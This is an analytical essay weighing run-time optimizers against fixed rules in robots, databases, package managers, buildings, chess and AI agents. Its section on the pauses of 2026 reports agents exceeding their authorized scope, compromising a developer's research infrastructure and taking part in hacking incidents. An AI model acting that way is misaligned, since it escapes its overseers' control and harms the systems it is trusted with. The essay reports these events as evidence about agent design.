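Walking robots show more clearly where each method fails. For years, most of the best four-legged robots used optimizers to plan their steps. Researchers then used simulation to train neural networks that could guide robots through mud, snow and loose rubble, where the optimizers' models of the ground were often wrong.

Trained networks have trouble with stepping stones. At the start of training a robot moves almost at random, and it learns only if it sometimes succeeds. If a random step lands on a stone one time in 20, the robot will cross five stones in a row about once in 3.2 million attempts, which is too rare to learn from. A planner avoids this problem because it computes where to put each foot from a map of the stones.

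Fabian Jenelten and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2024) combined the two approaches in a system where a planner optimizes the footholds and a trained network moves the legs to reach them. In tests against each approach alone, the system was accurate on sparse footholds, where purely trained policies tended to fail, and more robust than purely model-based controllers on slippery or soft ground. The network could also follow footholds from planning methods not used in its training.

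Neither method replaces the other in this hybrid. The trained network handles the fast task of moving the legs, where the model is poor, and the optimizer handles the slower task of choosing where to step, where the number of possible situations is enormous. The layering is similar to a refinery's, with MPC above PID loops, except that the lower layer is trained. Boston Dynamics has described the reverse arrangement for its Spot robot, in which a trained network chooses settings for an MPC controller below it.

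These systems count against the strong form of the inferiority hypothesis, because engineers with a good trained policy still found a use for run-time search. They also count against the expectation that better solvers will simply displace fixed rules, because engineers chose networks for the lower layer when robots' onboard computers were faster than ever.

### A scheduling rule for data centres

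Google's data centres have to decide continually which computer should run each incoming job. A poor choice strands resources. If a machine has used all its memory, its idle processors are no use to anyone. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a better rule for this decision. AlphaEvolve has language models propose changes to a computer program, tests each version automatically, and builds on the versions that score well. Here it tested the rules on a simulator with records of past workloads. The search was extensive, but the rule it produced fits on a few lines. For each machine with enough room,

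score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

where c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use and m is the share of its free memory. The scheduler favours machines with higher scores.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free gives c = m = 0.5 and a score of −3. A machine with 20 processors and 8 gigabytes free gives c = 0.1 and m = 0.5, for a score of −5.8. The second machine has more room, but the job would take half its free memory and only a tenth of its free processors, so the remaining processors are more likely to be stranded. The last two terms in the formula penalize this imbalance.

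Google reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average. The company chose the short rule over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because the rule performed better and was easier for engineers to understand, debug, predict and deploy. Critics of optimizers attribute these virtues to simple designs, and Google considered them in a decision with a great deal of money at stake. However, this is Google's own account, and nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison.

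The result fits poorly with Flint's contrast between search and design. He expected search to produce artifacts that are hard to understand, but here it produced a formula that an engineer can check on paper. This is because AlphaEvolve searched for short programs, whereas training a network adjusts thousands or millions of numbers that have no meaning individually.

This result is not a defeat for embedded optimizers, because the rejected alternative was a trained network, which needn't search at run time. The winning rule is itself a borderline optimizer. It scores every suitable machine and prefers the best, which meets the definition of comparing candidate actions against an objective, but it never looks beyond the present job. If the rule counts as an optimizer, Google kept the search and improved the objective; if not, the result is a win for design-time optimization. Either way, the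 comparison favours a readable rule over an opaque one and doesn't show whether a scheduler that planned several jobs ahead would do better. To find out, Google would have to test the rule against a solver that considers many jobs and machines together, and count the solver's computing time against it.

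## Why optimizers appear in some fields and not in others

Databases and power grids run optimizers while airliners don't, and a comparison between two insulin pumps can't explain that difference. If inability is the main reason for leaving optimizers out, adoption should depend on how hard they are to compute and verify. If the main reason is inferiority, fields should do without optimizers even where they are easy to compute and verify, except where searching afresh for each case brings unusually large benefits. Those benefits need to be measured separately from adoption, or critics could invoke the exception for every field that turns out to use optimizers.

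### When searching case by case pays

The toy model by Hubinger and colleagues offers such a measure. With a budget of P bits, N kinds of case, and a run-time search that supplies x bits and costs f(x) to build in, the optimization that reaches each case is

x + (P − f(x)) / N

If P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x, each bit of run-time search adds one bit to every case but removes 10/N bits of tuning from it, so search gives a net gain only when N exceeds 10.

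| Kinds of case (N) | No run-time search | 50 bits of search | 100 bits of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 55 | 100 |

In this version, every bit of search displaces the same amount of tuning, so the best design is always all search or all tuning. If f(x) is x² instead, each bit of search displaces more tuning than the last, and the designer should stop adding search when the next bit would displace N bits of tuning. With 10 kinds of case, that happens at 5 bits of search, for a total of 102.5 bits per case instead of 100. The x² version is probably closer to real engineering, where many designs combine a little search with a lot of tuning.

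Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. N is vague, since a chess program faces either one game or an astronomical number of positions, depending on how the task is divided. They assume that f(x) hardly depends on the environment, because optimization is much the same procedure everywhere. In practice, some problems have a structure that lets search work with very little computation, and others don't. Computing power also limits x.

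Both hypotheses fit the formula. A defender of the inability hypothesis would say that f(x) was too high or the ceiling on x too low, while a critic would say that N is small for most products. Comparisons within one field are more useful for separating the hypotheses, since the engineers have similar computers and training. Comparisons between industries can't separate them, because industries differ in too many ways.

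### Databases with and without a query optimizer

A relational database stores data in tables. Its users write requests, called queries, in the language SQL. A query describes the result they want but not how to get it. To find customers in Oslo who bought a certain lamp, the database could start with the customers in Oslo or with the orders for the lamp. A component called the query optimizer estimates how much work such plans would take and picks the one that takes the least. There can be many plans, since a query that combines 10 tables one at a time can take them in 3.6 million different sequences.

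Query optimizers are among the oldest and most common embedded optimizers. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (Tian, 2025) reports that their core design in industry has barely changed for nearly half a century. Yet they work from a poor model, usually assuming that conditions are independent when they estimate how many rows a plan will produce. Suppose a table lists a million cars, of which 10% are Hondas and 1% are Accords. The optimizer would estimate 1,000 Honda Accords, but there are 10,000, because every Accord is a Honda. If it plans to look up each car's owner separately at a millisecond per car, the job takes 10 seconds instead of the estimated 1, while reading the whole table of owners would have taken 5.

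These errors are common. *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025) revisits a 2015 experiment in which the same researchers ran 113 queries on a database of films. Every system they tested routinely misjudged the number of rows, often by a factor of ten or more for complicated queries. In PostgreSQL, a popular free database, about 10% of the queries didn't finish in a reasonable time because of these errors. When the researchers supplied the true row counts, most queries ran about as fast as before, but a substantial fraction became much faster. Searching more plans helped much less, so the weak part was the model rather than the solver.

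The query optimizer has lasted fifty years despite being unreliable because it chooses only among plans that produce the same result. The inability hypothesis, read strictly, predicts that it would not have lasted. A bad plan wastes time but still gives the right answer, so engineers never have to verify that the optimizer found the best one. Engineers also limit the wasted time. Tian writes that the aim has moved from finding the best plan to avoiding very bad ones. Some databases switch methods partway through a query when the row counts differ from the estimates, and Microsoft's SQL Server can go back to the last plan that worked well.

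DynamoDB, which Amazon launched in 2012, has no query optimizer. Its basic operations store, fetch, change or delete one item, identified by a key. Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon DynamoDB*, explain that many customers care more about consistent speed than about typical speed, because one slow request can hold up everything that depends on it. For example, if a web page makes 100 requests and each has a 1% chance of being slow, 63% of page views will be slow. They also conclude that designing for predictability over absolute efficiency makes a system more stable. During a 66-hour sale in 2021, DynamoDB handled up to 89.2 million requests a second from Amazon's own systems, with response times below 10 milliseconds.

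In *DynamoDB's Best Feature*, Marc Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, points out that the work behind an SQL query depends on the data already in the database and on how good the optimizer is. So a programmer can't tell how much work a query will cause, and a service can't turn away requests that need too much work before it has started on them. Each DynamoDB request, by contrast, is a small and well-defined piece of work.

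Developers still have to optimize, though. AWS's *NoSQL design for DynamoDB*, a page of the product's documentation, explains that developers can query the data efficiently in only a limited number of ways. They therefore have to know their queries in advance and arrange the data to suit them, which means optimizing by hand at design time. This is sensible for a shopping cart, where a program repeats the same few requests billions of times, but it suits an analyst badly because she may ask something new every hour. In the terms of the toy model, N is small for the cart and large for the analyst.

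This contrast favours the inferiority hypothesis, since Amazon's engineers knew query optimizers well and had all the computing power they wanted. But the optimizer was only one of their reasons for leaving traditional databases. Elhemali and colleagues blame Amazon's early trouble with these databases on connection management, interference between workloads, and upgrades. The overloads Brooker describes came mainly from memory and disk contention. His complaint is also partly about unreliability, because a service could use accurate optimizer estimates to decide which queries to refuse. Even then, the programmer would not know how much work a query would take when writing it.

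Engineers have treated newer optimizers with similar caution. Researchers have proposed many that learn from past queries, but according to Tian and Leis et al., industry rarely uses them, partly because they are hard to explain and may suddenly make a query slower. *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (2025) proposes a more conservative approach for recurring queries, which tries alternative plans while nobody is waiting and stores a new plan only after a test run shows that it beats the old one. Engineers can therefore move the search back to design time when cases repeat.

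### Choosing versions of software

A package manager installs software along with the other packages it needs. Suppose a program needs packages B and C, but B works only with version 1 of D, and C works only with version 2. If the computer can hold only one version of D, the package manager has to look for other versions of B or C that work with the same version of D. With 50 packages and 10 versions of each, there are 10⁵⁰ possible combinations.

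*Version SAT* (2016), an essay by the programmer Russ Cox, proves that choosing compatible package versions is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The proof turns a standard hard puzzle into an installation problem. The puzzle is to satisfy every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Each variable becomes a package with versions 0 and 1, which can't both be installed. Each condition becomes a package with three versions, each requiring a different one of the condition's three alternatives. Installing all the condition packages together therefore solves the puzzle.

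Programs called SAT solvers solve puzzles of this kind, and they have improved greatly. *NP-Complete isn't (always) Hard* stresses that many industrial problems are far easier than the worst case. By 2016 the package managers of openSUSE, FreeBSD and Eclipse all used SAT solvers. Another package manager, 0install, had started with rules of thumb but had to switch to a SAT solver. Spack, also a package manager, uses a solver to choose versions and compilers together, as *dependency resolution methods* (2026) describes. A solver that accepts any valid combination is a borderline optimizer, but many package managers are also designed to favor some combinations, usually those with newer versions.

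This history fits the inability hypothesis well because engineers adopted search as solvers became dependable. The answers are also easy to check, since a short program can confirm that a list of versions breaks no rules.

The programming language Go, by contrast, stopped using a solver to choose package versions. Its earlier tool, dep, used one that tended to take the newest versions that fit, according to golang.design's *Go under the hood*. In *Go & Versioning*, Cox (2018) proposed a replacement that does no search, and the Go project accepted it within about two months. *Minimal Version Selection* (2018) describes the method. For each package it depends on, a package lists only the oldest version it can work with. If B requires at least D 1.3 and C requires at least D 1.4, Go installs D 1.4 even if D 1.5 is available, unless something requires the newer version.

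Go can select package versions without search because none of its rules offers a choice. Each rule requires a version, forbids one, or has the form "if this version is present, that one must be too". Following the requirements from package to package therefore gives a single smallest answer, in time proportional to the number of requirements, and the program is only a few hundred lines long. Even one conditional conflict, such as "if X is present, Y must not be", would break this structure and could make the problem hard again. Go's designers avoided such rules by asking programmers to keep new versions compatible with old ones, and by treating an incompatible new version as a separate package that can be used alongside the old one.

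A faster solver would not have addressed Cox's objections. His method is predictable and gives users versions as close as possible to those the programmer worked with. He also doubted the answers a solver produces. A combination may have no reported conflicts only because nobody has tried it. If the solver finds no combination that works, it is hard to explain to the programmer what to do next.

Go's engineers gave up a working solver, so the solver's absence is better evidence for inferiority than most absences are. There are good replies to Cox, however. A participant in *Pkg3 vs. Go's vgo*, a discussion among users of the Julia language, pointed out that programmers can record the chosen versions in a file. Anyone can then reproduce the result, regardless of how the versions were chosen. Go's designers also had the unusual advantage of being able to set compatibility rules for everyone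 who uses its packages. *Package Managers à la Carte* (2026), a survey of more than thirty package managers, finds that the hard problem can be avoided in principle, but only by leaving out some of what real package managers do. And if D 1.4 breaks B in spite of the rules, Go doesn't look for another combination, so a person has to fix the problem.

### Refineries and buildings

Heating an office building looks like an easy job for model predictive control (MPC). Rooms warm up slowly, so the controller has minutes to compute. If it fails, people are uncomfortable for a while and a thermostat can take over. Under the inability hypothesis, office buildings should therefore have adopted MPC early, as refineries did.

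Most ordinary buildings still use fixed rules, although trials of MPC have gone well. In 2011 Jan Široký and colleagues reported that MPC had cut the heating energy of a university building in Prague by 15 to 28%. David Sturzenegger and colleagues at ETH Zurich later ran an occupied Swiss office building with MPC for seven months. They reported in 2016 that the controller was reliable and kept people comfortable, and that in simulation it clearly beat the building's previous controls. But they concluded that in similar buildings, lower running costs alone probably wouldn't justify the initial investment.

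Suppose an office spends $50,000 a year on heating and cooling, and MPC saves 20% of that, or $10,000. If the model and installation cost $60,000 and upkeep costs $4,000 a year, the owner breaks even after ten years. The large refinery column in the earlier example recovers the cost of its model in about nine months. Modelling doesn't shrink in proportion to the energy bill, and each building needs its own model. The work also requires people who know both buildings and control. Samad and colleagues consider this combination, knowledge of the field and of control, necessary for innovative control in any field.

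Data centres support this explanation. In 2018 Google announced that software was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predict the energy use of different combinations of settings, and the system picks the combination with the lowest predicted use among those within safety limits. Local controls check the settings before applying them. Google reported average savings of about 30%. Cooling a data centre resembles cooling an office, but the energy bill is large enough for the savings to pay for the model.

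The building trials thus favour the inferiority explanation, because the optimizers were judged to be worse value for money. The Swiss engineers had an adequate model and a working optimizer, but still thought the simpler controls were the better buy. Software that fitted a model automatically from a few months of thermostat readings could reverse that conclusion. Habit and ownership also matter. A landlord who pays for the controller gains little if the tenants pay the energy bills, and so has little reason to install an optimizer even if it is clearly worth its price.

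### Chess with and without search

Chess lacks most of the drawbacks that complicate the other cases. The rules are a perfect model, a mistake can only lose a game, and nobody has to certify the program, so the main thing left to consider is the gain G from searching.

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues wrote that games like chess were arguably "only adequately solvable" with search in the finished program. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a chess program without search. They trained a neural network on positions from 10 million games, scored by Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate, without working out any replies. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people, so chess is adequately solvable without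 explicit search.

The network still played worse than Stockfish. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning, because when every good move has an estimated 99% chance of success, the estimates don't show which ones lead to checkmate. The researchers let Stockfish take over in some of these positions. The network's skill also depended on search, since it had learned from scores that Stockfish computed by searching.

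A program without explicit search may still look ahead. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of another program, Leela Chess Zero, with its search switched off. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the program's move after next from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. The network appeared to use this information when it chose its next move. This shows that removing explicit search doesn't guarantee a program that never looks ahead, though it doesn't prove that the network compares many plans.

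The strongest chess programs combine learned judgement with search. In matches published in 2018, DeepMind's AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and beat Stockfish, which examined about 60 million. AlphaZero's network made up for the thousandfold difference in search but did not replace search. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020 and kept the search. When playing strength is all that counts, engineers keep the optimizer even though fixed judgement has become very good. That refutes the strong form of the inferiority hypothesis if chess counts as an open-ended task. It is little evidence for or against the weak form, which rests largely on drawbacks that chess programmers don't face.

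### Ten fields side by side

The table adds three fields discussed earlier: airliners, power grids and insulin pumps. "Many" cases means the artifact often meets situations for which a stored answer would be poor. The cost of failure takes backups into account. An answer is easy to check if a short calculation can show that it is acceptable or close to the best. The last column gives the hypothesis the row favours.

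| Field | Distinct cases | Cost of failure | Checking answers | Model | Identical copies | Optimizer | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL databases | Many | Low | Hard | Poor | Many | Yes | Neither |
| Key-value stores such as DynamoDB | Few | High | Hard | Poor | Many | No | Inferiority |
| Package managers with solvers | Many | Low | Easy | Partial | Many | Yes | Inability |
| Go's package manager | Many | Low | Easy | Partial | Many | No | Inferiority |
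| Refineries | Many | Low | Hard | Costly | Few | Yes | Neither |
| Office buildings | Few | Low | Hard | Costly | Few | Rarely | Inferiority |
| Chess programs | Many | Low | Hard | Exact | Many | Yes | Inability |
| Airliners | Few | High | Hard | Good | Many | No | Neither |
| Power grids | Many | High | Easy | Good | Few | Yes | Neither |
| Insulin pumps | Many | High | Hard | Fair | Many | Mostly | Inability |

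"Neither" means both hypotheses predicted the outcome about equally well. Airliners, for example, have expensive failures that are hard to rule out, as a defender of inability would emphasize, but also a simple design that works well. The tie of three rows to three is uninformative because several of the fields were included to pair one that uses an optimizer with one that doesn't.

The number of distinct cases best predicts whether a field uses optimizers. In nine of the table's ten rows, all except Go, fields with many cases use them and fields with few don't. The features that matter most to the inability hypothesis predict less well. Expecting optimizers where failures do little harm gives the right answer in six rows, and expecting them where checking is easy does so in five, no better than guessing. This is only a partial test of inability, because the table has no column for computing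 time, which roughly predicted the order in which MPC spread.

Even nine matches out of ten is weaker evidence than it looks. If someone filled in five columns by tossing coins, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of them matched the optimizer column, or its exact opposite, in nine or more rows. The real entries are also open to bias, because whoever fills them in already knows which fields use optimizers. Airliners have "few" cases because the right constants change smoothly with speed and altitude, so a table can cover them. But the right dose of insulin also changes fairly smoothly with glucose, and one could argue that pumps deserve "few" and airliners "many". Swapping those two entries would leave only seven matching rows, and five columns of coin tosses would produce a match, or an opposite match, at least that good 88% of the time.

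Go shows how easily this happens. Changing its entry to "few", on the grounds that its rules leave only one answer to find, would make the column match all ten rows, but those rules are part of the solution. Go's programmers started with the same problem of choosing among versions as everyone else, and an entry that depends on how engineers solved a problem can't help explain why they solved it that way.

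A fairer test would apply the same definitions to fields that were not used to choose them, such as lifts, traffic lights and compilers. Someone who doesn't know how those systems work inside could estimate the number of distinct cases from a description of the task.

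## AI agents in software as a test under way

Engineers settled on their designs for databases and refineries long ago, but they are still choosing designs for AI agents, so both sides can write down predictions before anyone knows the results. An AI agent is a language model (a neural network that produces text) that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor over several steps to pursue a goal a person has set.

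### Workflows and agents

Developers can fix the order of the steps themselves or leave it to the model. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, first published in December 2024, calls a system with fixed steps a workflow and reserves "agent" for one in which the model directs its own steps. In a workflow, ordinary code calls the model at each stage and passes the result to the next. In an agent, the model picks an action, gets the result and picks another, until it finishes the task or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

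Suppose a hospital wants software to prepare requests for insurers to approve treatments. A workflow always looks up the patient's cover, then checks that the treatment is medically necessary, then lists any risks. If the patient changed insurers last month, an agent could find the new policy first, though it could also waste time on irrelevant records. In the table, which uses invented numbers, 90 of 100 requests are ordinary and 10 are unusual.

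| Design | Ordinary requests handled correctly | Unusual requests handled correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | 89 | 2 | 91 |
| Agent | 85 | 7 | 92 |
| Workflow that passes unusual requests to an agent | 89 | 7 | 96 |

The combined design does best, provided the software can identify unusual requests. Anthropic calls this arrangement routing. It recommends workflows, which are predictable and consistent, for well-defined tasks, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. This advice is close to the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, in which run-time search helps when there are many kinds of case.

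### How far an agent is an optimizer

An agent that chooses actions at run time to reach a goal may not be an embedded optimizer, even though it looks like one. An embedded optimizer compares candidates against an objective, while a language model may produce its next action without considering any other. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* likens a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to search and relies on rules of thumb, many of which came from slower searches in the past. The post predicts, as Vendrov does, that networks rely mostly on such rules, with some search-like parts, because a single pass through the network leaves little room for search.

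The post predates current agents, which aren't confined to a single pass through the network. A commenter also described an experiment in which a 12-layer network learned from a few examples about as well as a conventional method that took 5,000 optimization steps, so the fixed number of layers may be less of a limit than it seems. Agents count as embedded optimizers only in a broad sense until researchers better understand what happens inside these models.

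Some workflows fit the strict definition better than agents do. A developer can have a model write ten versions of a program, run the same tests on each and keep the one that passes the most. The steps are fixed, but the system compares candidates against an explicit objective, much as AlphaEvolve did when it found Google's scheduling rule. A coding agent that tries a fix, runs the tests and tries again if they fail also searches, but it stops at the first fix that passes.

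Counting agents is therefore not the same as counting optimizers. The choice between workflows and agents tests a related question, whether engineers will let an artifact work out its own course of action when they could have fixed one beforehand. The critics' arguments about predictability and debugging apply equally to that choice.

### Developers' advice since 2024

In its 2024 post, Anthropic advised developers to find the simplest solution and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. It warned that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one bad step ruins the task, an agent completes 60% of ten-step tasks but only 8% of fifty-step tasks. Raising the success rate of each step to 99.5% would let it complete 78% of the fifty-step tasks.

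Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (March 2026) reports that three patterns cover the vast majority of production uses: steps in sequence, steps in parallel, and a loop in which one part evaluates another's output. Models had improved greatly in the preceding 15 months, but Anthropic still recommended fixed structures, as the inferiority hypothesis predicts.

The components of those structures had changed, though. The 2024 post built its workflows mostly from single model calls, while the 2026 post arranges whole agents that make their own decisions. Fixed rules sit above these agents, the reverse of a refinery, where an optimizer sits above fixed rules. The agents could take over more of the decisions without anyone changing the workflow around them.

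Anthropic's advice to start simple is fairly credible because it runs against the company's short-term interest. Customers pay by the amount of text a model processes, and agents process more. The company's promotional guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, is more favorable to agents and recommends them for complex work with no preset path. All of this is one company's advice, so it is weak evidence of what developers in general think.

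### What companies have deployed

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues' *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) provides better evidence about the designs companies use. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or pilot use.

Of the 20 teams, 16 used structured workflows. In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. People checked the outputs of 74% of the systems. The step figures come from 60 systems and the checking figure from 31. Even with random sampling, the true values could be from 56% to 80% for the ten-step limit and from 59% to 89% for human checking. The sampling wasn't random, since the researchers found many participants through their own professional networks. They present the results as evidence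 of how teams work and not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Practitioners named reliability as their main challenge, and they often lacked a quick way to check an answer. A team that automates insurance approvals, for example, may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval comes late or someone loses money. Computing time was rarely an obstacle. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and the interviewed teams considered running costs negligible next to the pay of the experts whose time they saved. In the rule G > K + V + p × L, K was therefore small, and the difficulty lay in V, the cost of verification, and p × L, the expected loss from failures.

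Coding agents are easier to check because they can compile a program and run its tests. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without constraints, and that agent worked in an isolated environment with strict automated checks. This favours the inability hypothesis, since the engineers gave the most freedom where the work was easiest to check, but a single system can't establish a pattern.

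Some of the teams' other reasons might still hold when models improve. The teams valued control for its own sake, and several had found that a newer model could break a system built around an older one. Pan and colleagues suggest that frequent human oversight may remain a deliberate design principle. They also report that 83% of practitioners who had evaluated alternatives preferred their agents to ordinary software or human workers. Most of the systems Pan's team studied closely were workflows, so this isn't evidence that self-directed agents beat workflows.

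The survey also covered design-time optimization. Only 9% of the systems used automated tools to improve the instructions developers give the model. Pan and colleagues' interviewees said they preferred methods they could control and interpret, which suggests inferiority. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low use to the difficulty of setting the tools up, which suggests inability.

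Nie and colleagues had a language model repeatedly improve programs for two machine-learning contests. In one contest, the best program with many functions beat 86.6% of leaderboard entries, while the best single-function program beat 72.7%. In the other, the single-function program did better, beating 75.6% of entries compared with 54.6% for the program with many functions. An engineer would have had to guess which structure to start with. Nie and colleagues' explanation and the interviewees' could both be right, since a tool that needs this much guesswork is also hard to control.

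### How reliable agents are

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers estimate how long a human expert would need for each task, then fit a curve to each agent's results (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). An agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months for six years. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that it then rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

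Few businesses can use software that fails half the time. Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. Its odds are then 2 to 1 on a two-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a one-hour task. To succeed 99% of the time, it would be limited to tasks that take a person about 2.4 minutes or less. Engineers might therefore allow an agent only a few steps between human checks even if its horizon is long.

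The measurements are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of these. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in how hard they are for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A defender of inability who names a horizon at which agents should replace workflows can't predict the date just by extending the early trend.

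*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. This weakness matters to the dispute because open-ended tasks usually require judgment and can rarely be checked automatically.

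Results from real work are more modest than the time horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for running finished models. The research institute Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the institute's standard for an employee.

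Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 16 minutes includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He calculates that projections from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap comes from METR timing its tasks with people who have general skills, while a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. The rest, in Naam's view, comes from benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a program can score.

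OpenAI's researchers used agents more as the agents improved. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, 62% more than in September. The inability hypothesis predicts that use will rise with success, though researchers can use agents heavily without giving them much freedom. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. But human researchers remained in control, and much of the speed-up came from using the models as assistants. A company can therefore gain a lot from a capable model while letting it direct itself still adds little.

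### Adoption without a clear profit

Large companies are adopting agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling agents, meaning that it had moved beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the figure stayed at 22%.

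Some of these agents may be workflows. McKinsey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps autonomously, but a respondent whose company runs a fixed sequence of model calls could easily have reported using agents. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, a short note on Anthropic's post, complains that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone shares their definition.

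The share of respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI remained at 37%. This is weak evidence of hype, because the figure covers companies of every size and all uses of AI, so a benefit from agents would barely change it. Large companies made up a little over a third of the sample, so a 13-point rise in the share of them scaling agents adds less than 5 points to the overall share. Even if half of those additional companies had made their first profit from AI, the 37% would have risen by only about 2.4 points, roughly the margin of error for a random sample of this size.

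There are better signs that expectations ran ahead of results. The share of respondents in the previous year's survey who expected AI to reduce their company's workforce was about double the share who now reported that it had. But 32% said their company had decided against buying some software because coding agents could build it in-house, which suggests the agents were doing useful work.

Hype and competition could make companies adopt agents whichever hypothesis is true. If a rise like the one McKinsey found had a probability of 0.9 under inability and 0.8 under inferiority, it would favor inability by a Bayes factor of only about 1.1. Data on how many companies keep their agents after the first contract ends, or go back to workflows, would be more informative.

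### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 developers paused or withheld some advanced systems after agents exceeded their authorized scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service it was using for training, paused one form of training on the latest models it intended to release for two weeks, and added more restrictions in August after testing its Astra model. The Indian Express mentions several hacking incidents involving agents that year, after which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all leading laboratories to slow down.

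Both hypotheses predict that a company will withdraw an agent that does serious harm, so a withdrawal is weak evidence for either. If inability is the main explanation, developers will probably fix the fault and then let the agent operate as freely as before. If inferiority is the main explanation, they will probably switch to a more restricted design and keep it even after safeguards improve. OpenAI resumed some training under tighter security, and by November Epoch could test GPT-6.2 Astra. The company had clearly not given up on capable agents, but competition would have pushed it to keep developing them under either hypothesis.

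These incidents also differ from an unreliable solver's failures because breaking into a computer system takes considerable skill. A more capable agent may therefore fail less often but do more damage when it does. Suppose K is 10, V is 20, and an agent brings a gain of 100 with a 1% chance of a failure that causes a loss of 5,000. The agent is worth using by a margin of 20 units. A better model doubles the gain and halves the chance of failure, but its worst failure now causes a loss of 40,000. The expected loss rises from 50 to 200, which leaves the agent 30 units short of being worth using.

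A defender of the inability hypothesis would say that methods for verifying agents still lag behind what agents can do. A critic would answer that an agent free to choose its actions can choose harmful ones, so restricting those actions will remain the easier protection. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already restricted their agents in this way. One let its agent write bug reports but gave it no means of changing the systems it reported on.

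### Comparing designs at equal reliability

Most companies that choose workflows today are rejecting agents that fail more often, and both hypotheses predict that choice. Choices will be more informative for tasks on which an agent has become as reliable as the workflow at a similar cost. Suppose both designs handle 98% of the hospital's requests correctly. If developers of new products then choose the agent because it can handle a new insurer's rules without a redesign, inability probably explains the earlier use of workflows. If they still choose the workflow because they can see which stage went wrong and correct it, that is good evidence for inferiority.

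The limit on steps is easier to track. An agent that succeeds at 99.5% of its steps is about as likely to complete 100 in a row as one that succeeds at 95% is to complete ten. So if inability explains the limits that Pan and colleagues found, a tenfold drop in the error rate should raise those limits roughly tenfold, after some lag in adoption. If inferiority explains them, the limits should stay near ten steps even when agents rarely make mistakes. Researchers who repeat the survey will need to define a step the same way each time, because a single step may come to include an hour of work that an agent plans for itself. They should also leave out tasks where the law requires a person to approve each decision, since the limit there would stay low under either hypothesis.
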